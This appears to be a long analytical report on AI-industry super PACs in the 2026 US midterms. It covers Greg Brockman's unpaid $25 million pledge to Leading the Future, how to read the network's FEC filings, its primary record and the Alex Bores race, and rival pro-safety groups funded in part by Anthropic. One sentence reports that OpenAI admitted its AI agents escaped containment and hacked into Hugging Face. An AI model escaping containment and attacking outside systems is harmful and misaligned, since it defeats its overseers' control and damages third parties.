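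The group's positions changed that spring. OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which Build American AI also endorsed soon afterwards. Leading the Future publicly supported the RAISE Act, despite its network's campaign against Alex Bores. Transformer noted that the two groups' shifts matched OpenAI's. A donor holding back $25 million would have had some influence over these positions, but no document shows that Brockman used the money to change them.

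The argument that QuitGPT led Brockman to withhold the money is based on timing, since the campaign was loudest in February and March, when the payment was due. However, its first target was the gift to MAGA Inc., which Brockman had already made, and withholding money from a different super PAC would not have satisfied people angry about Trump. Brockman also did not mention customers in the published parts of his message. The pledge campaign may have come too late to affect his decision, since its website already lists the fake accounts that came to light around the start of June.

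The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that OpenAI employees helped fund, said pressure from inside and outside the company had caused the reversal. It may be right about the inside pressure, but it had an interest in claiming a victory. Its own role was probably small, because the press didn't report the employees' donations until July, a month after Brockman's message.

Other events help explain why he did not resume giving. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's help. That month Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. By then a new gift from OpenAI's president to a group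 known for attacking state regulation would have been very awkward.

Staff pressure most likely settled the matter in June, mainly by raising concern about OpenAI's reputation. Harm to that reputation was as much the employees' argument as a separate cause.

### Personal gifts and corporate gifts

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) quotes Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a group that wants more disclosure and oversight of corporate political spending. "Contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company," Freed said. He argued that boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's personal politics overlap with its business. Fearn adds that separating the person from the company is especially hard when the donor is still its president.

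Brockman himself had linked his donations to OpenAI, telling WIRED that they served the company's founding mission, which he called "bigger than companies". OpenAI therefore took much of the blame for the super PAC but had no say over its ads, even though Lehane had cited control as the reason for keeping the company's own money out.

Fairshake's largest gifts came from companies, and they were more dependable:

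| Donor | Recipient | First gift in this comparison | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinbase | Fairshake | $25 million, 2024 | One of its two largest donors for 2026 |
| Ripple | Fairshake | $25 million, 2024 | One of its two largest donors for 2026 |
| Ron Conway | Fairshake | $500,000 | Quit in August 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $25 million, 2025 | Gave another $25 million in early 2026 |
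| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, 2025 | Gave nothing more |

Whether a donor's company agrees with the super PAC matters more than whether the donor is an individual. Both donors who left were individuals, but five cases are too few for a rule, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders also gave as individuals and kept giving. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed state AI laws. Coinbase and Ripple wanted lighter crypto rules, and people who choose to work at a crypto company are likely to want them too.

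Some OpenAI employees whose job was to study the dangers of AI wanted stricter rules. Mission Local found that OpenAI employees who gave to AI super PACs chose the pro-regulation side, as Anthropic's did. The Brockmans' gift therefore went against the views of a vocal part of OpenAI's staff, while Anthropic's corporate gift to Public First matched the politics of its employees.

A super PAC can collect a pledge like Brockman's in full at the start, so that a later dispute at the donor's company can't interrupt it. Stopping halfway did not end the criticism of Brockman. On October 22, three weeks after the news broke, The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) contrasted the $25 million he had already paid with his signature on an AI safety accord.

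## What Leading the Future raised, spent and had left

Outside donors gave the Leading the Future network about $76 million for the 2026 elections, even though the Brockmans' second gift of $25 million did not arrive. The network had just over $20 million left after the campaign, so a shortage of cash did not by itself limit its spending. The missing gift mattered more for the next election, because it would have more than doubled the network's reserve.

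### How to read the accounts

The lead committee raised nearly all the money but bought no ads itself. By March 31, 2026, it had paid out $24.4 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Of this, $20 million went to American Mission and Think Big, $3 million to the Florida committee and $500,000 to the nonprofit, Build American AI. The lead committee spent less than $900,000 on its own running costs.

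These transfers make it easy to count money twice. By mid-October, Think Big had raised $25 million, but $24.5 million of that came from the lead committee, according to Transformer. Adding Think Big's total to the lead committee's $75 million would give $100 million, but would count the $24.5 million twice. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists a December total of $80.8 million for the network, which appears to include one $5 million transfer to Think Big. Without that transfer, the total matches the $75.8 million that Citation Needed listed in July.

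"Spending" can mean independent expenditures alone or a committee's total payments, which include overhead and transfers. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding together donations, PAC funds and election spending, because they are "the same money at three different stages".

The table below separates the network's announcements from its filings. "Paid out" includes transfers to affiliates.

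| Date | What the figures cover | Raised since launch | Paid out since launch | Cash on hand | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 25, 2025 | Whole network | More than $100 million | – | – | Announcement of pledges |
| December 31, 2025 | Super PACs and nonprofits | $125 million | – | $70 million | Announcement |
| December 31, 2025 | Lead committee | $50.3 million | $11.0 million | $39.3 million | FEC filing |
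| December 31, 2025 | The three super PACs | $50.8 million | – | $49.6 million | FEC filings |
| March 31, 2026 | Lead committee | $75.5 million | $24.4 million | $51.1 million | FEC filings |
| April 2026 | Lead committee and affiliated groups | More than $140 million | – | – | Announcement |
| June 30, 2026 | Lead committee | About $75 million | More than $44 million | $31.5 million | FEC filings |
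| Latest report before October 29, 2026 | Network's super PACs | About $76 million | – | $34 million | Press analysis of filings |
| After November 3, 2026 | Network | About $76 million | – | Just over $20 million | Press report |

### Why the announced totals were higher

In January 2026 the committee said the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million in cash, NOTUS (2026) reported. The super PACs' filings showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

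Unpaid pledges and money raised by the nonprofit, Build American AI, could explain the difference. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans each still had $25 million to pay. If the announcement included those pledges, the nonprofit may have raised the remaining $24 million or so. The cash figures fit this explanation, since the announced cash was about $20 million more than the super PACs held and the nonprofit had already begun an advertising campaign.

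No public record confirms it, however. NOTUS explains that nonprofits that run issue ads and avoid phrases such as "vote for" have to report only their total fundraising to the Internal Revenue Service, once a year.

Axios reported that by April the network had announced more than $140 million. Filings at the time showed about $76 million. The Brockmans' unpaid pledge could account for $25 million of the gap, and the other $39 million or so would have to be the nonprofit's money or further pledges. The network said it had "raised" the whole sum, which would be misleading if the total included a pledge that was already late.

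### What Andreessen Horowitz gave

Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave the full $50 million they had pledged, $25 million on August 22, 2025, and $25 million on February 11, 2026.

Some accounts double the amount Andreessen Horowitz gave because the FEC forms list each payment twice. They list $25 million from the firm, then $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, marked "partnership attribution". In the first quarter of 2026, these three entries add up to $50 million, but Leading the Future reported only $25 million in total contributions.

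Campaign Legal Center (2026) made this mistake in its complaint to the FEC. It listed $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from the firm, and so arrived at more than $125 million for the network. The network announced the same total in January, but this error can't explain the announcement, because the second payment had not yet arrived. Counting the first payment twice would have given only about $76 million.

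### Cash in October and after the vote

The lead committee gave each of its two party arms another $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Its cash fell by $19.6 million that quarter, so it can't have received another large gift. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

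Two reports in October gave different cash figures for the network. Hashim and Irwin wrote on October 16 that it had "over $20m". Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), put it at $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back on Contested General* (2026). The figures can both be true, but Hashim and Irwin may have counted only the balance of the lead committee, which had transferred another $4.5 million to Think Big since June.

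The higher figure fits the network's later spending. Its independent expenditures rose from $28.4 million in mid-October to $37.6 million by early December. It had reported about $4.65 million of the $28.4 million in the month before October 16. If it had $34 million on September 30, it would have finished with $20 million to $25 million.

On November 5, WIRED reported a final balance of just over $20 million in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Post-election filings did not come out until December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), so WIRED's number was probably either an estimate from earlier filings or a figure from the network itself.

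The network raised $76 million in donations, spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures and had $20 million left at the end, so about $18 million went to other costs. Payments to the Florida committee and the nonprofit, together with the lead committee's early running costs, account for more than $4 million of that. Think Big paid out at least another $4 million beyond its independent expenditures. The rest probably includes similar costs at American Mission and later transfers to the nonprofit.

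Building the Future's funding is still unclear because Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists no donors. The lead committee may have paid for its ads in October, or a new donor may have appeared.

### Fairshake's much larger reserve

At the start of 2026, Fairshake's lead committee had $191 million in cash and its two affiliates had another $2 million, according to *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Set up to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (Moore, 2026). Some reports give $191 million and others $193 million because only some include the affiliates. The comparable figure for Leading the Future is $49.6 million across its three super PACs, about a quarter as much.

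Even if the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz had paid the rest of their pledges by New Year, the network would have had about $100 million, roughly half of Fairshake's cash. Fairshake took in $73.8 million in the second half of 2025, nearly as much as Leading the Future raised for the whole election.

Leading the Future raised only $76 million, so it could not have matched the $131 million that Fairshake's network spent in 2024. Fairshake had a head start because it already had donors and money left over from 2024, but Leading the Future invited the comparison in its launch announcement.

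### What the missing $25 million changed

The second gift would have brought donations to about $101 million, a third more than the network received. The payment was due by the end of March, when the lead committee already had $51.1 million. Three months later the committee still had $31.5 million, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would let it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

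The network could have increased its independent expenditures by about half before it ran out of money and needed the Brockmans' second $25 million.

The network's managers may have wanted to keep $20 million for 2028 whatever happened, in which case another $25 million in donations might have meant another $25 million in ads. Independent expenditures did slow after Brockman's decision in June, with the total rising by less than $4 million between Citation Needed's July count and mid-October. But super PACs often save their money for the fall, and most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. A group short of money would have had good reason to skip those races first.

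The lost gift had a clearer effect on the reserve, which would have been about $45 million after the vote instead of $20 million. After the 2024 election, Fairshake used its reserve as a threat for the next one, and its donors had already promised to add $73 million. Leading the Future has announced no comparable pledges for 2028.

A single donation could rebuild the network's small reserve, since Andreessen Horowitz has twice written the group a check larger than its final balance. But even a large reserve would frighten politicians only if they believed the group would use it. The network's caution in the fall probably did more to make them doubt that than the missing gift did.

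### Whether Brockman's exit discouraged other donors

Citation Needed's list of top donors shows no large gift to Leading the Future's network after Andreessen Horowitz's payment on February 11. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for the rival group Public First, told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away", Bot Mutiny reported, but the largest backer had paid its pledge in full.

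That was four months before Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he would not give more, and more than seven months before the public found out, so his decision can't have caused the early part of the drought in donations. Other donors could have noticed in April that his payment was missing from the first-quarter filing, but a late payment is a weak reason not to give.

Ron Conway is the only donor known to have turned against the network after the news broke. Jay Carney, who works for him, said in October that Conway regretted giving it money. Hashim and Irwin suggest a different cause, that the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves. Conway had left Fairshake over a similar complaint in 2024. He gave Think Big $500,000 in October 2025, so the network lost at most a future gift.

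Andreessen Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the network's money and the Brockmans gave one-third. All other donors combined, including Conway, Perplexity and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, gave $850,000, or about 1%. After the Brockmans stopped giving, the network depended almost entirely on Andreessen Horowitz.

### The payments through Delaware companies

The FEC filings show how much the network's party arms spent but very little about who did the work. By late October, American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. The payments total $38.7 million, though The Intercept described the total only as more than $30 million.

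The Campaign Legal Center had objected to these payments in its May 5 complaint, when they totaled about $10.5 million. By then Think Big had put about 97% of its spending through Lantern, and American Mission had put about 94% through Summit Ridge. Lantern and Summit Ridge were both formed on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. The center found no website for either.

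American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and even banking fees. No other federal committee had reported paying the company. Its only other known client was American Mission Florida, part of the same network.

The legal dispute is whether the two companies are genuine vendors. Campaign Legal Center argues that they are extensions of the super PACs, which would require the PACs to name the firms that made the ads and did the other work. The shared founding date and lack of outside clients are good evidence that the companies were set up to serve the network. They do not prove that the companies did no work of their own, since a real contractor can have only one client.

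The payments continued after the complaint. American Mission (2026) reported paying Summit Ridge about $102,000 in early June, with Summit Ridge's address still listed as a mailbox in Reno. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept it was possible that the real vendors did not want their names in FEC reports. That is plausible given how unpopular the AI industry had become.

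Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics were legal and did not respond to The Intercept. In late October, nearly six months after the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint, the FEC still lacked the quorum it needs to act on it.

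## Choosing whom to back and oppose: the primaries and the Alex Bores race

Leading the Future made nearly three-quarters of its independent expenditures in party primaries. Almost every candidate it backed won, though few of those races appear to have been close. It spent about a third of its primary money attacking Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who then lost to another supporter of AI regulation.

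### How the network chose its races

On the Republican side, the network looked for safe seats with no incumbent. Retirements and redistricting had opened several in Texas, and American Mission concentrated on them, according to The Texas Tribune. A few hundred thousand dollars also buys far more attention in a House primary than in a November Senate race. On the first primary night, in March 2026, the network backed three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina with at least $500,000 each. All three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

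Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two strategists, told Fox News that these wins had "allowed us to expand our footprint" into more Republican primaries. President Trump had already endorsed at least two of the candidates in the new round.

The Democrats the network backed were more often incumbents. In May it endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, all of whom had said AI needs regulating, according to Axios. The network accepted that position because it was asking for national rules itself. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, said that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

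In April the network also endorsed its first candidates for state legislatures, all Republicans, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). One was Daniel Perez, speaker of the Florida House. For a group that wants fewer state AI laws, a friendly speaker may be more useful than a new member of Congress, since a speaker can often stop a bill before anyone votes on it.

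News Times (2026) reported that the two AI networks mostly stayed out of each other's races. In Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, both backed Kevin Hern. According to Transformer, American Mission spent $252,902 on him and Public First's Republican arm spent $808,341. Hern won, so both networks could count the race as a victory.

### What the ads said

Chris Gober's primary in Texas shows how the network usually advertised. Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, was running for the seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican. American Mission spent about $747,000 on him through late February, more than it spent on any other congressional candidate in Texas. About half of that went to airing a single ad, which called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight".

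The ad's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". An ad for Jessica Steinmann, who won the Republican primary in a nearby district, was similarly vague, promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation". The network's ads for Democrats had different themes but were no closer to AI. One ad for Hoyle praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs, according to ArcaMax.

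Polls explain the silence about AI. In March, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so praising the industry could have hurt the candidate. AI also mattered too little to most voters to justify that risk. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39.

Such an ad can still serve the donors, because the candidate knows who paid for it even if the voters do not. But a victory after such an ad is no better evidence of voters' views than Fairshake's victory in Ohio was. In July, with most of the primaries over, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

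### The record in the primaries

By July 9, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and one, former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. That is a 96% win rate in the 26 decided races. Depending on the last two primaries, the final rate for all 28 was between 89% and 96%.

The network also helped fund a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. In August, he easily won the Republican nomination with Trump's endorsement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Five takeaways from Florida, Alaska, and Wyoming primary elections* (2026).

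A 96% win rate was ordinary in the 2026 primaries. Trump's endorsees also won 96% of theirs (Conroy and Yang, 2026, *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026*). On the Democratic side, candidates endorsed by center-left groups won 90% of their House primaries (Holtz, 2026, *The Center-Left Outperformed Progressives in House Primaries*). A super PAC could have backed the same candidates as Trump and these groups, run no ads, and reported almost the same record.

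The tallies leave out margins, so the number of close races is uncertain. The details that The Texas Tribune, Transformer and Fortune (2026) give for seven of the candidates suggest that it was small:

| Candidate | Primary | Network's reported spending | How contested it was | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Gober | Texas 10th (R) | $747,000 | Open seat, crowded field | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8th (R) | $511,000 | Open seat, crowded field | Won |
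| Tom Sell | Texas 19th (R) | $579,000 | Had more than double any rival's vote before the runoff | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough | Texas 32nd (R) | $130,000 | Runner-up quit before the runoff | Won |
| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma Senate (R) | $253,000 | Both AI networks backed him | Won |
| Joseph Morelle | New York 25th (D) | $504,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd (D) | More than $1 million | Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him | Lost |

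Jackson is the only loser in CNBC's count, so Sell must have won. Jackson's race was also the only one of the seven where the rival network spent heavily on the other side. He was a risky choice even without that opposition, because he had pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013.

Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries went to races where the outcome was in doubt. This could be true even if few races were close, because 42% of the money went to the Bores primary alone. Leading the Future's own spending was almost as concentrated on that race. By July it had spent about $16.5 million supporting candidates and $8 million opposing others, according to Citation Needed. It spent an average of roughly $590,000 on each candidate it supported and nearly 14 times as much opposing Bores.

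### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores was a 35-year-old state assemblyman who had worked at Palantir. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House. The district runs through Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and is a safe Democratic seat.

Bores had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the Assembly. It requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Leading the Future supported the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, which had lighter reporting requirements and penalties, but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version, CNBC reported.

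But other legislators had supported the bill, including Micah Lasher, the assemblyman who beat him. Bores stood out because he had led the effort and was running for an open seat in Congress. Kovacevich thinks the network opposed Bores partly to warn other politicians that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, told Michigan Public before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates.

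### What each side said and spent

The network released its first ad against Bores in December 2025, together with an ad about Gober. The Bores ad attacked AI regulation directly, unlike the Gober ad, according to Gold in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The network argued in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

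That argument depended on Democratic primary voters worrying about the AI industry's growth, and Bores could easily answer it. He said a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he had stood up to them. By June, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, was calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests in an ad, according to Fortune (2026). The charge was odd coming from a committee the AI industry funded, but it suited the audience better. During one commercial break in a June debate, three of the five ads were about Bores, one against him and two for him.

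Neither side could show early on that its ads were working. In March, each network gave Transformer a poll of the race. Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The two networks had spent a combined $2.55 million by then. Think Big alone had spent $4.17 million by early June, and it nearly doubled that total before the June 23 vote.

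The published totals for the race run from $15 million to $27 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives $8.15 million against Bores and $19.26 million for him. Sledge's total of $21.3 million is lower because it covers only the two main networks. Together the figures imply this breakdown:

| Who spent | Position on Bores | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Against | $8.15 million |
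| Public First | For | About $13.15 million |
| **The two networks together** | | **$21.3 million** |
| Other pro-safety groups | For | About $6.1 million |
| **All AI groups** | | **$27.4 million** |

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* supports the second line, since it puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million.

*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of about $15 million for Public First, nearly $2 million too high to fit Sledge's total. Stan may have included You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which had spent $1.9 million by early June, according to Transformer. Larsen, an Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million later that month, Fortune (2026) reported. If he paid it, his money and the $580,000 from a smaller group, Dream NYC, would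 account for nearly all of the $6.1 million in the table. Michigan Public also reported "more than $15 million" just before the vote, but that figure covers both sides.

A super PAC funded by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher, and Hochul and Nadler both endorsed him. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

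Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%. In remarks to supporters, he told the two big AI companies that had taken a strong interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### Did the attacks beat him?

Leading the Future tried to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. NOTUS called his defeat one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. Fairshake had a similar success against Katie Porter in California in 2024. Bores would have won if about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to him, and $8 million of advertising against him could plausibly have lost him that many votes.

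But groups funded by the AI industry together spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Much of that support might never have come if Leading the Future had left him alone, because the rival groups presented their spending as a defense against its attacks. No comparable crypto fund had defended Porter.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. He said the backlash then lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The Verge's *AI tried to bury this politician* likewise described Bores as an obscure assemblyman whom the attacks had turned into a symbol of AI regulation.

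Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores famous, but the single-digit polls are weak evidence that his support would have stayed that low without them. Little-known candidates often start low in a crowded field and gain support once they begin to campaign. Bores also had a strong issue to run on, even without the super PAC's opposition.

Lasher's advantages are the simplest explanation for the result. He was the expected winner and had the party establishment behind him. He also got $10 million in help from Bloomberg, more than the $8.15 million Leading the Future's network spent attacking Bores. Together that came to about $18 million, slightly less than the AI groups spent for Bores. Because both sides spent so much, nobody can tell from the vote totals how much difference Think Big's ads made.

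The network had reason to stay quiet about Bores's defeat even if it thought it was responsible. It had other Democrats to support, and boasting would have reminded their voters who was paying for the ads. Calvin also took the network's silence as a sign that it knew it was not responsible, but that reads too much into it.

The network gained very little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centers. After winning, he promised to pursue the same AI regulation that Bores had wanted. Leading the Future had removed an unusually knowledgeable opponent without gaining an ally. To justify the $8 million it spent, the campaign would have to make other politicians more cautious.

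### What evidence would show deterrence

Bores warned that the spending would discourage other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI. In an op-ed before the vote, he claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject, according to Gizmodo. If true, that is the best sign that the threat was working. But Bores was campaigning for his own election, and party leaders might have given the same advice because voters cared more about other issues.

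Some candidates spoke up anyway, which is evidence against deterrence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, on the day Bores lost. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic". Fiefia's case is only a partial test, though, because he faced nothing like the $8 million campaign against Bores.

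The state bills that legislators sponsor are a better measure of the Bores race's effect than their general statements in favor of regulation, since the network endorsed Hoyle, Menendez and Torres even though they had made such statements. Legislators who plan to run for Congress have the most to fear. If they introduced fewer bills that go further than the industry wants after June 2026, or agreed to weaken them sooner, while colleagues with no plans for higher office carried on as before, the Bores race would be a plausible cause.

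Votes in Congress would be another test. If many of the senators who rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 accepted a similar one after seeing what happened to Bores, deterrence would be one possible explanation, and a stronger one if those who changed sides were about to face difficult primaries.

Politicians also learned from Bores's race that an attack could bring them $19 million in support, though they could not count on that much. Kovacevich doubted that the two sides would fight another battle like this one, and state legislators had only this case to help them judge whether anyone would pay for a defense next time.

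## Rival AI super PACs and what OpenSecrets counted

Leading the Future faced well-funded opponents from its own industry, which Fairshake had not faced on this scale in 2024. The largest was Public First, a network funded in part by Anthropic and employees of several AI companies. By July 2026 it had made $20.8 million in independent expenditures, compared with Leading the Future's $24.7 million, according to Citation Needed. Brad Carson, who co-founded the network, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

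### Public First and its committees

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Like its rival, it has an arm for each party. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends on Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which spends on Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties. All three are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action.

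Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes the committees as having "donated to" candidates, including Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio. Super PACs cannot legally donate to candidates, so Reuters presumably meant independent expenditures.

Leading the Future's large donors give to its lead super PAC, which has to name them. Axios reported that Public First's Democratic arm received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter of 2026 and another $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC. The filings list the nonprofit as the source of the $10 million but don't name its donors. In Citation Needed's July count, the three super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent more than twice that. Transfers from the nonprofit probably explain the difference.

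About three-quarters of Public First's spending by July supported Democrats, mostly because of the Bores race, which took nearly two-thirds of its money. It had spent $4.7 million supporting Republicans. Leading the Future had split its support more evenly, spending $9.3 million for Republicans and $7.2 million for Democrats, but all its attack ads targeted Democrats. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

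By early July, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost, CNBC reported. That is a 91% win rate, close to Leading the Future's 96%, and the same doubts apply to it. Carson said the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

Public First's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million in the bank at the end of June, while Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million. Axios judged the safety groups "far behind" in fundraising. But the nonprofit's bank balance, which does not appear in FEC filings, probably mattered most.

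### Anthropic's two gifts and Amodei's $1 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts of $20 million, the first announced in February 2026 and the second in July (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters also reported the July money as an addition to February's. Three weeks before the July announcement, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first donation (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

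The reasons changed somewhat between the two announcements. In February, Anthropic (2026) complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards. In July it put more weight on the growing power of AI models, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says neither gift may go toward electing or defeating candidates at any level of government. The nonprofit can still spend the money on lobbying and issue ads. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore pay for an ad about AI safety but not for one asking Manhattan Democrats to vote for Bores.

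The restriction is less strict in practice than it sounds, because a nonprofit that pays for issue ads with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in one quarter. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, but outsiders cannot verify this because the nonprofit does not publish its donors or what each gift paid for.

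Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend on elections. The gift became public in mid-July, when *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and sent nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Amodei's money therefore probably helped pay for election ads. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future 25 times as much as Amodei gave Public First.

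Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing for rules that would help its business. Anthropic answers that regulation would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller competitors. That answers the charge that it wants to crush start-ups, but it could still gain an advantage over its large rivals, since a company that already publishes its safety tests would spend less to comply than one that does not.

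Molly White of Citation Needed said the conflict between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The donations only partly fit that view. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the Public First super PAC more than $2 million, though those at Google and OpenAI had no commercial reason to help Anthropic.

### The Guardrails Alliance and smaller safety groups

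The Guardrails Alliance is further to the left. Progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with support from tech workers and labor unions, according to Blavity. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against billionaires' election spending. Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, language that Public First's Republican arm would be unlikely to use.

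The group bought its first ads, supporting Bores, five days before the New York primary. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reports that it had raised $5 million by then. At the end of June it had less than $400,000 in cash. It may have spent most of the money in those two weeks, or the $5 million may have included pledges.

In October, Guardrails Alliance turned to opposing candidates backed by AI money. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, according to Hashim and Irwin.

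Guardrails Action, which appears to be a sister organization, also wrote to candidates that month. It warned them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The letter used Fairshake's method against the AI industry. But Fairshake could back up its threats with more than $100 million, whereas the letter's force depended much more on voters' dislike of AI than on the sender's money.

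Two other super PACs spent about as much as the Guardrails Alliance or more. Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back had spent $3.3 million supporting Bores by mid-July, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an updated NPR story. Tomorrow Together, a new safety PAC, announced $4 million in spending in October.

### Other groups on the industry's side

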